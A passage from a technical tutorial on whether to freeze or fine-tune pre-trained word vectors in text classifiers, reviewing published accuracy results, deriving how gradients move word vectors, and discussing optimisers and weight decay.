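The amount of labelled data matters most. Training on the task changes a word's vector only when the word occurs in a training example. The peculiarities of individual reviews largely cancel out when a word occurs in a thousand of them, but if it occurs in only one, its vector moves to suit that review's label, whatever the word means. This is a form of overfitting, in which a model learns patterns in its training examples that don't hold elsewhere. Freezing the vectors prevents it in the embedding layer.

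The choice also depends on how much the task's text differs from the pre-training text. In news articles, "sick" mostly means ill, while some reviewers use it as praise, and a classifier with frozen news vectors cannot adjust the word's vector. The task may also depend on a distinction that pre-training barely captures, whatever the text, such as that between "good" and "bad". Fine-tuning can correct both problems if the labelled data contains enough examples.

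The risk of overfitting also depends on how many of the model's weights are in the embedding layer, which usually holds most of them. In the network that Kim built for MR, a dataset of film-review sentences, the embedding layer has 5.6 million weights and the rest of the network has 0.36 million. Fine-tuning the vectors therefore means training about seventeen times as many weights as keeping them frozen. MR has 10,662 sentences averaging 20 words, so the embedding layer has about 26 weights for each word of labelled text, counting repeats.

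### Kim's classifier, step by step

Kim's network is a simple convolutional one, and later studies used it so often that it is worth following a sentence through it. The embedding layer first replaces each word with its 300 numbers. A filter then looks at h neighbouring words at a time. It has one weight for each of their 300h numbers, and at position i it computes

c(i) = max(0, w · x(i) + b),

where x(i) is the vectors of the h words joined end to end, w is the filter's weights and b is a constant. The filter moves along the sentence one word at a time, and the network keeps only its highest value. There are 100 filters each for windows of three, four and five words, so every sentence, long or short, ends up as 300 numbers. An output layer turns these into a probability for each label with the softmax function. During training the network sets a random half of the 300 numbers to zero at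 each step (dropout), so that it cannot rely too heavily on any one filter.

The toy vectors for "film", "good", "bad" and "plot" can illustrate a filter with a two-word window, weights (0, 1, 1) for the first word and (1, 0, 0) for the second, and b = −1. On "good film bad plot", the filter gives 1.2 for "good film", 0 for "film bad" and 0.9 for "bad plot", and the network keeps the largest value, 1.2. The same filter gives 1.0 for "bad film", so it responds to judgements of a film but barely distinguishes "good" from "bad". With frozen vectors, the network has to learn weights that magnify the small difference between the two adjectives, such as (−5, 5, 5), which give 5.5 for "good" and 4.0 for "bad". With fine-tuning, it can also move the two vectors apart.

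Kim trained four variants. One started from random vectors and trained them, one kept the Google News vectors frozen, and one fine-tuned them. The last had two copies of the Google News table, or channels, one frozen and one fine-tuned. It applied each filter to both and added the results. The variants shared the same data splits and the same starting values for the filters and missing words. These are their accuracies in per cent, all with CBOW vectors except in the random column:

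| Data set | Random | Frozen | Fine-tuned | Two-channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR (film reviews) | 76.1 | 81.0 | 81.5 | 81.1 |
| SST-1 (film reviews, five grades) | 45.0 | 45.5 | 48.0 | 47.4 |
| SST-2 (film reviews, two grades) | 82.7 | 86.8 | 87.2 | 88.1 |
| Subj (subjective or objective) | 89.6 | 93.0 | 93.4 | 93.2 |
| TREC (types of question) | 91.2 | 92.8 | 93.6 | 92.2 |
| CR (product reviews) | 79.8 | 84.7 | 84.3 | 85.0 |
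| MPQA (opinion phrases) | 83.4 | 89.6 | 89.5 | 89.4 |

Pre-training made much more difference than fine-tuning. Frozen vectors beat random ones on every data set, by 3.7 points on average. Fine-tuning then added 0.6 points on average, mostly from SST-1, where accuracy rose from 45.5% to 48.0%. On the customer reviews in CR, accuracy fell slightly, from 84.7% to 84.3%. Some of the other differences amount to very few texts. For example, the 0.8-point gain on TREC is four of its 500 test questions.

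SST-1 may have gained most because its five grades require a classifier to tell "good" from "great", as well as positive from negative. It has 11,855 sentences, but Kim also trained on labelled phrases from them, which made the training set about ten times as large. SST-2 had the same advantage and gained only 0.4 points, so the extra data can't be the whole explanation.

Kim hoped the frozen channel would keep the two-channel model from straying too far from the original vectors, and that this would help most on small data sets. The model scored highest on CR, the smallest data set, and on SST-2, but it scored below plain fine-tuning on the other five. Kim suggested an alternative in which each pre-trained vector stays frozen but gains a few extra dimensions that can be adjusted during task training.

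Even in 2014, word vectors did not always give the best results. In Kim's table of earlier results, a Naive Bayes classifier that used only counts of words and word pairs scored 93.6% on Subj, slightly above all four variants. On TREC, a system with 60 hand-written rules reached 95.0%.

### How much of the difference is noise

Kim reported one figure per variant, but training the same network twice on the same data gives slightly different results because the starting weights, dropout and order of the examples are random. Zhang and Wallace (2015), in *A Sensitivity Analysis of (and Practitioners’ Guide to) Convolutional Neural Networks*, measured this variation with Kim's network and the same Google News vectors. They ran ten-fold cross-validation, which tests on each tenth of the data after training on the rest, 100 times with the same splits. With fine-tuned vectors, the average accuracy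 on CR ranged from 82.95% to 84.56%. This 1.6-point spread is about four times the 0.4-point difference Kim found between frozen and fine-tuned vectors on that data set.

Their appendix allows a better comparison of the two settings, since each figure is the mean of ten repetitions. The ranges are in brackets:

| Data set | Frozen | Fine-tuned | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 80.60 (80.27–80.85) | 81.17 (81.00–81.38) | +0.57 |
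| SST-1 | 46.21 (45.68–46.85) | 47.09 (46.50–47.66) | +0.88 |
| SST-2 | 84.89 (84.56–85.16) | 85.50 (85.31–85.66) | +0.61 |
| Subj | 92.89 (92.66–93.06) | 93.19 (93.08–93.45) | +0.30 |
| TREC | 90.62 (90.09–90.82) | 91.54 (91.17–91.90) | +0.92 |
| CR | 83.48 (82.99–84.06) | 83.86 (83.52–84.15) | +0.38 |
| MPQA | 89.55 (89.18–89.81) | 89.21 (88.90–89.51) | −0.34 |

In Zhang and Wallace's experiments, fine-tuning gave a small gain on six of the seven data sets, and on four of them the ranges for frozen and fine-tuned vectors do not overlap. On MPQA, frozen vectors did better with every number of filters tried, from 10 to 2,000 per window size, although Zhang and Wallace wrote that fine-tuned vectors "uniformly outperformed" frozen ones. The gain on SST-1 was about a third of Kim's. Zhang and Wallace trained only on whole sentences, while Kim also trained on phrases, and this extra data may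 have contributed to Kim's larger gain. They also tested by cross-validation, whereas Kim used the standard test set.

The ratio of numbers in the embedding table to running words of labelled text is only a rough warning that fine-tuning may do harm. MPQA has the highest ratio of the seven data sets, about 59, because its texts are phrases of three words on average, and this would explain why fine-tuning did harm there. But TREC has the next highest ratio, 48, and gained the most from fine-tuning. A few very common words in questions, such as "who", "where" and "many", probably decide most of TREC's labels, and these words get plenty of training even in a small data set.

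Other settings often mattered more than the choice between freezing and fine-tuning. On MR, a network with a single window size reached 77.9% accuracy with a one-word window and 81.7% with a seven-word window. Averaging each filter's values over the sentence, instead of keeping the highest, cut accuracy on TREC from 91.6% to 83.3%. Replacing fine-tuned Google News vectors with fine-tuned GloVe vectors lowered accuracy by 1.4 points on SST-1 and raised it by 0.4 on Subj. A comparison of frozen and fine-tuned vectors may therefore reflect a poorly chosen network unless a reasonable window size is found first.

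Zhang and Wallace also tried one-hot vectors, which give the network no information about which words are alike. Accuracy was 1.8 to 5.6 points lower than with frozen Google News vectors. They expected the gap to shrink with more data, and said learning vectors from scratch may be best when there are many labelled examples.

### With 25,000 reviews, the starting vectors hardly matter

Kim's data sets consist of single sentences or phrases. Lebret and Collobert trained on 25,000 complete film reviews, several times as much text, and compared six sets of vectors, none of them from word2vec. Each vector had 50 numbers. Their network resembles Kim's, with 1,000 filters over windows of five words. The figures are accuracies in per cent for the version with a non-linear layer, averaged over ten runs:

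| Starting vectors | Frozen | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Euclidean PCA (compressed word counts) | 74.85 | 89.70 |
| Hellinger PCA (the same counts, compressed differently) | 84.20 | 89.89 |
| LR-MVL (another compression method) | 85.33 | 90.06 |
| Turian (neural language model) | 85.33 | 89.99 |
| HLBL (another neural language model) | 85.51 | 89.58 |
| Collobert and Weston (neural language model) | 87.54 | 89.77 |

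The sets of vectors scored from 74.85% to 87.54% when frozen, and the range narrowed to 89.58% to 90.06% after fine-tuning. The vectors of Collobert and Weston, which were the best when frozen, came fourth after fine-tuning. They had taken about two months to train, while the Hellinger PCA vectors take less than three hours on a single processor. The slower method scored 3.3 points higher when the vectors were frozen, but had no advantage after fine-tuning. With this much labelled data, almost any reasonable set of vectors will do for fine-tuning, but the choice matters more if the vectors will stay frozen.

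The table has no results for random starting vectors, so it can't show whether pre-training was necessary here. Even the worst pre-trained set caught up, but random vectors might also have reached 89%, or they might have fallen well short.

Fine-tuning helped much more here than in Kim's experiments, by 2.2 to 14.9 points. One likely reason is the larger training set. Another is that vectors of 50 numbers hold less information than vectors of 300, so freezing them hurts performance more.

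The effect of fine-tuning also depends on the task. Lebret and Collobert fine-tuned the same six sets for tagging names in news text, measured by F1, which penalises both missed names and false alarms. The gains were only 0.6 to 2.8 points, and the best and worst sets were still 3.3 points apart afterwards. Their explanation was that recognising a name depends mainly on grammar, which general vectors already capture well, while judging a review depends on sentiment, which these vectors capture badly.

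### With a few hundred texts, freezing wins

At the other extreme, fine-tuning can do harm. In *Learning Emotion from 100 Observations*, Buechel, Schwartz and colleagues (2020) trained networks to predict how strongly people would rate emotions such as joy or anger in a text. They used the Google News vectors for 1,000 English headlines, word2vec vectors trained on Twitter for up to 2,252 English tweets per emotion, and fastText vectors trained on Wikipedia in the matching language for 718 Polish sentences and 192 Portuguese ones.

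Each model's score was the correlation between its predictions and the human ratings, where 1 is perfect. Averaged over the data sets and five kinds of network, models scored .28 with random vectors that were updated during training, .58 with fine-tuned vectors and .63 with frozen vectors. The order was the same for every kind of network. Pre-training raised the average correlation by at least .30, far more than in Kim's experiments, and fine-tuning the pre-trained vectors lowered it by .05.

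Buechel and colleagues suggested that the many extra weights led to overfitting, but they did not test this. Their training procedure probably made overfitting worse. They had so little data that they set none aside for deciding when to stop, and they trained every network for 200 passes. Kim stopped training when accuracy on held-out examples no longer improved, as did Zhang and Wallace. Fine-tuning with such a stopping rule, or with a lower learning rate for the vectors, might have hurt performance less.

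Ridge regression, a much simpler linear method that keeps its weights small, reached .60 on the average of each text's frozen vectors, more than any of the five networks achieved with fine-tuning. It reached only .42 on counts of words and short phrases. Even when the team cut the set of headlines to 100, networks with frozen vectors beat the count-based model. The median guess among 25 emotion researchers had been that networks would need 10,000 examples to match traditional methods.

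### Random vectors, trained and frozen

Kim's random start lost to pre-training on about 10,000 sentences. Kocmi and Bojar (2017), in *An Exploration of Word Embedding Initialization in Deep-Learning Tasks*, had far more data, at least 3 million training sentences for each of four tasks. None of the tasks assigns a label to a whole text, but tagging comes close, since it labels every word as a noun, verb and so on. Another was language modelling, predicting the next word. Its score is perplexity, roughly the number of words among which the model is still undecided, so lower is better. They tried random vectors with several standard deviations as well as the Google News vectors:

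| Starting vectors | Tagging, trained | Tagging, frozen | Perplexity, trained | Perplexity, frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, standard deviation 10 | 85.2% | 47.3% | 77.0 | 79.4 |
| Random, standard deviation 1 | 87.9% | 87.1% | 61.4 | 78.7 |
| Random, standard deviation 0.01 | 90.8% | 63.2% | 56.4 | 82.8 |
| Google News | 90.9% | 88.4% | 54.4 | 60.2 |

When training could change the vectors, small random numbers did as well as pre-trained ones in tagging and nearly as well in language modelling. Even a table of zeros reached 90.7% in tagging. The remaining advantage of pre-training was speed. The language model reached a perplexity of 60 after 7.9 million training examples with the Google News vectors and after about 12 million with small random numbers. But in the fourth task, reducing words to their dictionary forms, the pre-trained vectors were slower than most of the random starts.

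More surprisingly, a tagger with frozen random word vectors got 87.1% of the tags right, only 1.3 points behind one with frozen Google News vectors. Random vectors can work because they make words easy to tell apart. The cosine similarity of two random vectors with 300 numbers is typically within about 0.06 of zero, so each word has a nearly independent code, and the later layers can learn from millions of examples what each code stands for. This doesn't help with a word that is rare in the training data, because its code doesn't resemble those of similar words. Accuracy also depended on the scale of the random vectors, falling to 63.2% with much smaller numbers and 47.3% with much larger ones. In language modelling, which requires much more information about each word than its part of speech, frozen random vectors did far worse than the Google News ones.

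A classifier that does well with frozen pre-trained vectors may not be using their meaning. To find out, one has to train the same classifier on frozen random vectors of a suitable scale and compare the results. Kim's experiments lack this control because their random vectors were trainable.

Kocmi and Bojar also trained a second set of word2vec vectors on their own training data, which matched the tasks exactly but was much smaller than Google News. These vectors did slightly worse than the Google News ones in all four tasks, most clearly in translation, at 11.7 BLEU against 12.4. This is some evidence that a close match does not make up for a smaller corpus when the task's text is fairly general, as theirs was. The result could be different for tweets or medical notes.

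### Where the method stands in 2026

Pre-trained word vectors no longer give the highest accuracy. *Contextual Embeddings* (2020) found that classifiers with GloVe or even random vectors often came within 5 to 10% of BERT's accuracy when trained on the full training set. Larger models have since widened that gap.

Cunha, Rocha and Gonçalves (2025), in *A thorough benchmark of automatic text classification*, compared three kinds of classifier on 22 data sets, including most of Kim's. The simplest kind was linear models and decision trees on TF-IDF features, which weight each word by how often it occurs in a text and how rare it is elsewhere. The second was fine-tuned transformers such as RoBERTa, an improved BERT, and the third was fine-tuned open language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. On Subj, the best TF-IDF model scored 89.1, RoBERTa 96.9 and Llama 3.1 98.4; on SST-2, they scored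 79.1, 93.2 and 96.5. The benchmark did not include networks with word vectors, but Kim's fine-tuned network scored 93.4% on Subj and 87.2% on SST-2, between the TF-IDF models and RoBERTa on both. This comparison is loose because the data splits differ and because the benchmark reports macro-F1, the average F1 over the classes, instead of accuracy. The two measures are close when classes are of equal size.

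*Online Social Support Detection in Spanish Social Media Texts* (Shahiki Tash, Ramos and colleagues, 2025) compared TF-IDF models, convolutional and recurrent networks with GloVe or fastText vectors, transformers and GPT-4o on 3,189 Spanish YouTube comments. GPT-4o was best at recognising supportive comments, with a macro-F1 of 0.853. A transformer was best at the two finer tasks, which were identifying whether the support was for a person or a group, and which group. The networks with word vectors did not come first in any task.

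For skip-gram itself there are recent figures on AG News, a set of 120,000 training articles in four topics. Dorukbaşı and Türker (2026), in *Visibility Graph Representations of Word Embeddings for Text Classification*, averaged the vectors of each article's words and passed the average to a small network, which amounts to freezing the vectors. They kept only the 1,500 words most useful for telling the topics apart. *LLMs or Naive Bayes?* (2026) used the same data to compare Naive Bayes with large language models that had seen no labelled examples. Together with the results of Cunha and colleagues, this gives a rough ranking:

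| Method | AG News score | Study |
|---|---|---|
| Averaged GloVe vectors | 80.9 | Dorukbaşı and Türker |
| Averaged skip-gram vectors | 85.9 | Dorukbaşı and Türker |
| Averaged CBOW vectors | 86.2 | Dorukbaşı and Türker |
| Averaged fastText vectors | 88.9 | Dorukbaşı and Türker |
| Language model of 27 billion parameters, no labelled examples | 89.0 | *LLMs or Naive Bayes?* |
| Naive Bayes | 89.1 | *LLMs or Naive Bayes?* |
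| BERT vectors | 90.9 | Dorukbaşı and Türker |
| TF-IDF with a linear classifier | 91.8 | Cunha and colleagues |
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 94.2 | Cunha and colleagues |
| Llama 3.1, fine-tuned | 95.7 | Cunha and colleagues |

Dorukbaşı and Türker's figures come from single runs, so which of skip-gram and CBOW scored higher means little. But two methods that used no word vectors did better than averaged skip-gram vectors. Averaging weakens the signal from the few words that identify a topic, and with 120,000 labelled articles a classifier can learn directly what most words indicate. The limit of 1,500 words probably did not hurt skip-gram much, because its accuracy had stopped rising at about 1,000. A network like Kim's, which keeps the strongest signal instead of the average, would presumably do better with the same vectors.

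The main argument for small classifiers is that they need less computation. Training and testing on SST-1 took Cunha and colleagues 14 seconds with a linear TF-IDF model, 6 minutes with RoBERTa and 87 minutes with Llama 3.1. A classifier on frozen word vectors should be much nearer the fast end of this range, since looking up a vector takes almost no computation. Speed in use can matter even more. According to *SwiftEmbed* (2025), transformers can't respond within 5 milliseconds under heavy load without special hardware, so its developers built a system on static vectors.

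Word2vec is also still used as a baseline, especially in languages with few resources. In *KuBERT* (2025), a recurrent network with word2vec vectors classified the sentiment of Central Kurdish texts with 71.4% accuracy, compared with 75.4% for a new Kurdish BERT. On a second data set, of more than 12,000 texts, the scores were 82.0% and 87.1%. *Transforming Chatbot Text* (2025) used word vectors to distinguish human writing from text generated by GPT models. The best of six classifiers for each type of vector reached 94.9% accuracy with word2vec, 97.4% with GloVe and 98.4% with BERT.

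For new projects, static vectors derived from transformers are a stronger option. Model2Vec, a tool from the developer Minish, condenses a transformer into a table with one vector per token. Minish's *Model2Vec as a fasttext alternative* (2025) reports an average classification score of 66.0 for Model2Vec and 52.0 for fastText. Minish was testing its own product, but it also found that fastText matched human ratings of word similarity better, 59.3 to 55.2. Users have been able to fine-tune classifiers built on Model2Vec since February 2025, according to the project's PyPI page, and Minish benchmarks full fine-tuning separately from logistic regression on the frozen vectors.

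### A decision procedure

None of these studies compared frozen with fine-tuned vectors on one task while varying the amount of data, so the numbers below are approximate.

1. Train a linear classifier on TF-IDF features first. It takes seconds, and if word vectors can't beat it they are not worth using. If accuracy matters more than cost and a good transformer exists for the language, fine-tune that instead.
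2. Otherwise, load pre-trained vectors, check their coverage and scale, and train the classifier with the vectors frozen. With fewer than about 2,000 labelled texts, keep them frozen unless held-out examples clearly favour fine-tuning.
3. With several thousand texts or more, train a fine-tuned version as well, and stop when accuracy on held-out examples no longer improves. Expect a gain of about half a point on 10,000 short sentences and possibly several points on 25,000 long reviews, particularly for sentiment.
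4. Run each version at least five times with different random seeds. If the gap is smaller than the spread between runs, choose the frozen version, which also leaves the vectors' general meaning intact.
5. With hundreds of thousands of labelled texts, try small random starting vectors too. They may do just as well, and the classifier then doesn't depend on an outside file.

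## How task training moves each word's vector

Fine-tuning adjusts the word vectors by gradient descent, along with the rest of the classifier. How far and in which direction a vector moves depends on the labels of the texts that contain the word, the network above the embedding layer and the training settings. The movement is easiest to follow in a classifier that averages word vectors.

### The gradient for one word

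Take a text of n words with label y, which is 1 for a positive text and 0 for a negative one. The classifier averages the n vectors and takes the dot product of the average with a weight vector u (unrelated to skip-gram's output vectors). The score is

s = u · (v(1) + … + v(n)) / n,

and p = σ(s) is the predicted probability that the text is positive. The usual loss is −log p for a positive text and −log(1 − p) for a negative one. In both cases its derivative with respect to s is p − y. The derivative of s with respect to the vector of one word occurrence is u/n, so by the chain rule the gradient for that occurrence is

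(p − y) u / n.

Gradient descent subtracts this gradient times a step size η, so the vector moves by η(y − p)u/n. The vectors of all words in a positive text move along u, and those in a negative text move the opposite way, whatever the words mean. Words that occur in the same mix of positive and negative texts therefore have vectors that move in the same direction.

With 300 numbers per vector, this leaves 299 independent directions in which nothing changes. This is not exact in real training, because u also changes and the line of movement turns with it. With more than two labels, each label has its own weight vector, and the updates are combinations of these vectors.

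### "Good" and "bad" move apart

In a small example, "good" starts at (0.9, 0.1) and "bad" at (0.9, −0.1), u is fixed at (0, 1), and the step size is 1. The training data are two one-word texts, "good" with label 1 and "bad" with label 0. The score of "good" is 0.1, so p = 0.525 and its vector moves by (1 − 0.525)u = (0, 0.475). The vector for "bad" moves by the same amount in the opposite direction.

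| | Before | After one pass | After ten passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| "good" | (0.9, 0.1) | (0.9, 0.575) | (0.9, 2.28) |
| "bad" | (0.9, −0.1) | (0.9, −0.575) | (0.9, −2.28) |
| Cosine similarity | 0.98 | 0.42 | −0.73 |

The first coordinate, which the task ignores, is still 0.9 in both vectors. If it recorded that both words are everyday adjectives, that information would still be there after ten passes. The cosine fell because the second coordinate grew, so a large drop in cosine similarity doesn't prove that fine-tuning has erased anything.

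The change also depends on the vectors' starting length. If both vectors were ten times as long, (9, 1) and (9, −1), one pass would lower their cosine similarity only from 0.98 to 0.96. Skip-gram vectors can differ a good deal in length, and *Effects of Pre- and Post-Processing on type-based Embeddings in Lexical Semantic Change* (2021) reports that their average length increases with the number of training pairs. That study continued skip-gram training on a new corpus and involved no classifier. Long starting vectors made its results worse, and normalising their length removed the drop.

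### Why the updates shrink

Each update is scaled by p − y, the classifier's error on that text, which approaches zero as the classifier fits the text. In the example, "good" moves by 0.475 in the first pass, 0.10 in the tenth and 0.01 in the hundredth. Its second coordinate is about 4.6 after a hundred passes, only twice its value after ten.

If a word occurs in both positive and negative texts, its vector eventually stops moving. For example, if "good" were the whole text of 90 positive and 10 negative examples, the opposing pulls would balance when the predicted probability of a positive label was 0.9, which corresponds to a score of log(90/10) = 2.2. If a word occurs only in positive texts, its vector keeps moving, ever more slowly, unless the training procedure stops it.

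*Vocabulary embeddings organize linguistic structure early in language model training* (2025) tracked the embedding layer of Pythia, a language model, over 142,000 training steps. The vectors' correlations with linguistic features levelled off after about 20,000 steps, but the vectors kept changing substantially. Pythia is trained to predict text, not classify it, so this is only indirect evidence about classifiers.

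### Convolutional and recurrent networks

In a convolutional network like Kim's, each filter keeps only its highest value, so only the words in that winning window receive a gradient from it. For a word at position j of the window, the gradient with two labels is

(p − y) · o · w(j),

where o is the filter's weight in the output layer and w(j) is the part of the filter that multiplies position j. If the filter's highest value is zero, no word gets a gradient from it.

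The earlier toy filter, with weights (0, 1, 1) and (1, 0, 0), had "good film" as its winning window in "good film bad plot". If the text is positive, p = 0.6, o = 0.5 and the step size is 1, this filter moves "good" by 0.2 × (0, 1, 1) and "film" by 0.2 × (1, 0, 0), but does not move "bad" or "plot". "Film" moves only because it is next to "good". In Lebret and Collobert's review classifier, one of the strongest negative filters responded most to windows such as "the worst film this year". Whenever such a window wins, all five words get a gradient.

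Kim's network has 300 filters, so most words of a short sentence probably fall in a window that max pooling selects for at least one filter. Dropout blocks the gradient through a random half of the filters at each training step. Unlike the averaging classifier, this network can move a vector in any direction, because its filters contain 1,200 separate pieces w(j), more than enough to span all 300 dimensions.

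A recurrent network reads a text word by word, updating a hidden state at each step. If only the final state feeds the output layer, the gradient for an early word has to pass back through every later step. If each step let 90% of the gradient through, a word 20 steps from the end would get 12% of it, and a word 100 steps from the end would get 0.003%. *Why and when should you pool?* (2020) found that combining the hidden states from all positions, by averaging or taking maxima, avoids this problem because part of the gradient reaches each position directly.

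### Attention and transformers

Attention replaces the plain average with a weighted one. The model compares each word's vector with a query vector q, divides the result by a constant λ and applies the softmax function, which gives the word an attention weight a. In *Understanding Attention for Text Classification*, Sun and Lu (2020) derive a gradient that, in the notation used here, is

(p − y) · a · [u + (s(w) − s) q / λ],

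where s(w) = u · v(w) is the word's own score and s is the score of the whole text. The term in u is the gradient of the averaging classifier with a in place of 1/n. The term in q changes how much attention the word will get. In a positive text, it raises the attention paid to words that score above the text as a whole and lowers it for those below. In a negative text it does the reverse.

The averaging account fits the start of training well, when attention is still spread almost evenly. *Approximating How Single Head Attention Learns* (2021) similarly describes models that first learn which words and outputs occur together, and only later which words to attend to. A plain average can even be enough. On long film reviews from IMDB, Sun and Lu's classifier reached 89.3% accuracy with λ = 10,000, which makes the weights almost equal, and 89.2% with λ = 10. On the shorter texts of SST, however,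 accuracy was 79.6% with λ = 10,000 and 82.2% with λ = 10.

Later in training, the attention a word gets and the movement of its vector reinforce each other. Lu, Mao and Nayak (2020), in *On the Dynamics of Training Attention Models*, studied sentences in which one "topic word" reveals the label, and derived a formula linking the length of that word's vector to the attention it gets. In a sentence with 20 other words, the topic word starts with about 5% of the attention and has half by the time its vector reaches a length of 2.8 (in units set by the query). More attention produces a larger gradient, which lengthens the vector further. On real film reviews, the relationship held early in training, but some words later departed from it.

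Lu and colleagues also found that topic words' vectors moved less when the classifier above the attention had two layers than when it was linear. They reasoned that a more flexible classifier can do more of the correcting itself.

A full transformer has many layers, so the gradient for a word also depends on the words around it. *Context Staircase* (Yao, Hang and Xu, 2026) analysed this in a simpler network that adds up the word vectors and passes the sum through a non-linear function. When the starting vectors are small and random, they first reflect how often each word occurs with each label, and only later how combinations of words relate to the labels. In one task, the network had to add two numbers and 1, then give the remainder after dividing by N. Each number occurs equally often with every answer, so at first all the number vectors pointed in nearly the same direction and the network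 learned nothing useful. The vectors later formed a ring, and the network solved the task.

Words like "not" pose a similar problem in sentiment classification because their effect depends on the word they negate. However, the two stages may be less distinct in fine-tuning, because pre-trained vectors are usually not tiny and already differ from one another.

### Frequency and association with a label

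At the start of training, p is close to 0.5 for most texts, so if all texts have the same length, the averaging classifier moves each word's vector in proportion to the number of times the word occurs in positive texts minus the number of times it occurs in negative ones. Suppose "good" occurs 60 times in positive texts and 40 times in negative ones, "superb" occurs 5 times and only in positive ones, and "the" occurs 500 times in each. The differences are 20, 5 and 0. "Good" therefore moves four times as far as "superb", although "superb" is the more reliable sign of a positive review, and "the" does not move.

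Wu, Shevchenko and colleagues (2025), in *Attention with Trained Embeddings Provably Selects Important Tokens*, proved that nearly the same holds for a simple attention classifier with random starting vectors. After one step, each vector has moved by approximately

(η/2) · [(positive occurrences − negative occurrences) / (all words in the data)] · u.

Wu and colleagues then trained classifiers to convergence on IMDB and Yelp reviews. The dot product of a word's vector with u rose steadily with the word's association with positive reviews, even in a two-layer model that the proof does not cover. The plots measure that association as a share of the word's own occurrences, which would put "superb" ahead of "good". The plots confirm the direction of the movement but don't show whether its size follows the formula. They also contain no rare words, because the researchers removed every word with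 fewer than 50 occurrences.

Sun and Lu found the same pattern on SST, IMDB and a set of newsgroup posts about hockey and baseball. Words strongly tied to one label generally ended up with large scores of the matching sign, while words spread evenly across the labels stayed near zero. They point out that a word's score u · v(w) can change because either the word's vector or u moves. A high score after training therefore doesn't prove that the vector has moved far.

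The effects of a word's frequency and its association with a label are hard to separate in these experiments. In Lu and colleagues' artificial data set, the vectors of the topic words grew long while those of the other words hardly changed. But the 800 training sentences contained each topic word about 100 times and each of the other words about three times, so the topic words would have received far more updates regardless of their association with the labels.

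In *FRAGE*, Gong, He and colleagues (2018) directly measured how far word vectors moved, though during training from scratch rather than fine-tuning. Vectors for the most frequent fifth of the vocabulary moved twice as far on average as the rest. That gap is small given how much more often frequent words are updated, perhaps because many of their updates cancel out. Rare words' vectors also stayed close to the origin. If they are still short when fine-tuning begins, even a small movement can change their direction considerably.

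The closest evidence on fine-tuned word2vec vectors comes from part-of-speech tagging. *Factors Influencing the Surprising Instability of Word Embeddings* (2018) describes a recurrent tagger that started with 128-number word2vec vectors and trained them by plain gradient descent. Its accuracy was 95.5%, compared with 85.0% when the vectors were frozen. The researchers used cosine similarity to compare each word's vector before and after training. In general, the vectors that turned most belonged to words whose nearest neighbours had varied between word2vec runs with different random seeds. The researchers suggested that fine-tuning may be correcting poorly determined vectors. However, the same pattern would appear if those words had short vectors, because the same update turns a short vector further and cosine similarity measures only the turn.

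### Why rare words pick up noise

Overfitting also affects words that occur more than once. In a balanced data set with two labels, a meaningless word that occurs in two texts has a one in two chance of appearing under only one label. With five texts the chance is one in 16, and with twenty it is about one in 500,000. Many rare words therefore happen to predict a label perfectly, and their vectors keep moving for as long as training continues.

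Texts that are hard to classify make this worse. Suppose a positive review consists mostly of negative words, or a negative review is mislabelled as positive. Its error p − y stays large, and each pass pushes the vectors of all its words towards the positive side. Training on other reviews pulls the common words back, but not an actor's surname that occurs only in this one. The classifier can end up fitting the review through the surname, and will then misclassify new reviews that mention the same actor.

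Java, Shahid and Agarwal (2024), in *Towards Operationalizing Right to Data Protection*, exploited such shortcuts to make data useless for training. They identified infrequent words strongly associated with one label, such as the director's name "Nolan" in film reviews, and inserted words like these into the training texts. GPT-4o and Llama models fine-tuned on the altered texts did worse on clean test data than they had without fine-tuning. Because the insertions made the words common, the experiment shows the harm of misleading words more than the effect of rarity.

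Java and colleagues also reported that gradients in a recurrent sentiment classifier were larger for rare words than for frequent ones. This seems to contradict the finding that frequent words move more, but they may have summed the gradients of all words in each frequency group, and the rare groups contain far more words. Their theoretical argument that a word's gradient must vanish as its count grows doesn't work. It requires the information carried by each occurrence to fall to zero, which would happen only if the word came to make up nearly the whole corpus.

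### Learning rate, optimisers and weight decay

With plain gradient descent, a word's vector at first moves a distance roughly proportional to the learning rate times the number of passes. A lower learning rate for the embedding layer therefore keeps the vectors closer to their starting points without slowing the rest of the network. Stopping training early also helps, particularly with rare words, whose vectors may otherwise keep drifting. Kim stopped early and also capped the length of the output layer's weight vectors at 3, which limits the word vectors' gradients because those gradients are calculated by multiplying by the output weights.

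Most classifiers use an adaptive optimiser, which adjusts the step for each number in a word's vector separately. Adagrad, for example, divides each gradient by the square root of the sum of that number's squared gradients so far. The first update is therefore as large as the learning rate, however small the gradient. If a word receives the same gradient 100 times, each number in its vector moves by a total of 18.6 times the learning rate, while a word that occurs once moves by the learning rate itself. The ratio would be 100 to 1 under plain gradient descent, so Adagrad moves rare words much further relative to common ones. Kim used a related method, Adadelta, and found that it gave similar results to Adagrad in fewer passes.

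Adam, now the more common choice, can move the vectors of rare words even further. It keeps running averages of the gradient and of its square, so it continues to move a vector for some time after the word occurs. With the usual decay rates (0.9 and 0.999), if a word first occurs after several thousand steps, that one occurrence moves each number in its vector by about 32 times the learning rate. At a learning rate of 0.001 this is 0.032, or about 9% of the standard deviation of the GloVe vectors described earlier. Some software offers a version of Adam that updates only the vectors of words in the current batch, which prevents this continued movement.

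Adaptive optimisers also change the direction in which a word's vector moves. If the gradient is proportional to u = (0.1, 1), plain gradient descent moves the second coordinate ten times as far as the first. The first step of Adagrad or Adam moves both coordinates equally far, including the first, which the task hardly uses.

Weight decay shrinks every number in a vector by a small fraction at each step. On its own, this leaves the vector's direction, and so its cosine similarities, unchanged. Combined with task training, it gradually removes any part of the vector that the task does not maintain. In the example with "good" and "bad", a decay of 1% per step would reduce the first coordinate, which the two words share, from 0.9 to 0.33 after 100 steps and eventually to almost nothing. The second coordinate would settle at about 3.4 for "good" and −3.4 for "bad", where the gradient balances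 the decay. The two vectors would end up pointing in opposite directions.

Typical decay rates are much lower than 1% per step, but their effect depends on how the software applies them. If it adds the decay to the gradient before Adam rescales it, and there is no other gradient, even a very weak decay can shrink each number in the vector by about the learning rate at every step. AdamW, a variant of Adam, avoids this by applying the decay separately.

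## Words that never appear in the task's training data

In use, a classifier receives words that were not in its training examples. An unseen word has a pre-trained vector but never occurs in the task's training data, whereas a missing word has no pre-trained vector. An unseen word's vector does not change during fine-tuning because it receives no gradient. The vectors of similar words in the training data do move, and the later layers adapt to their new positions.

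### An old vector among moved ones

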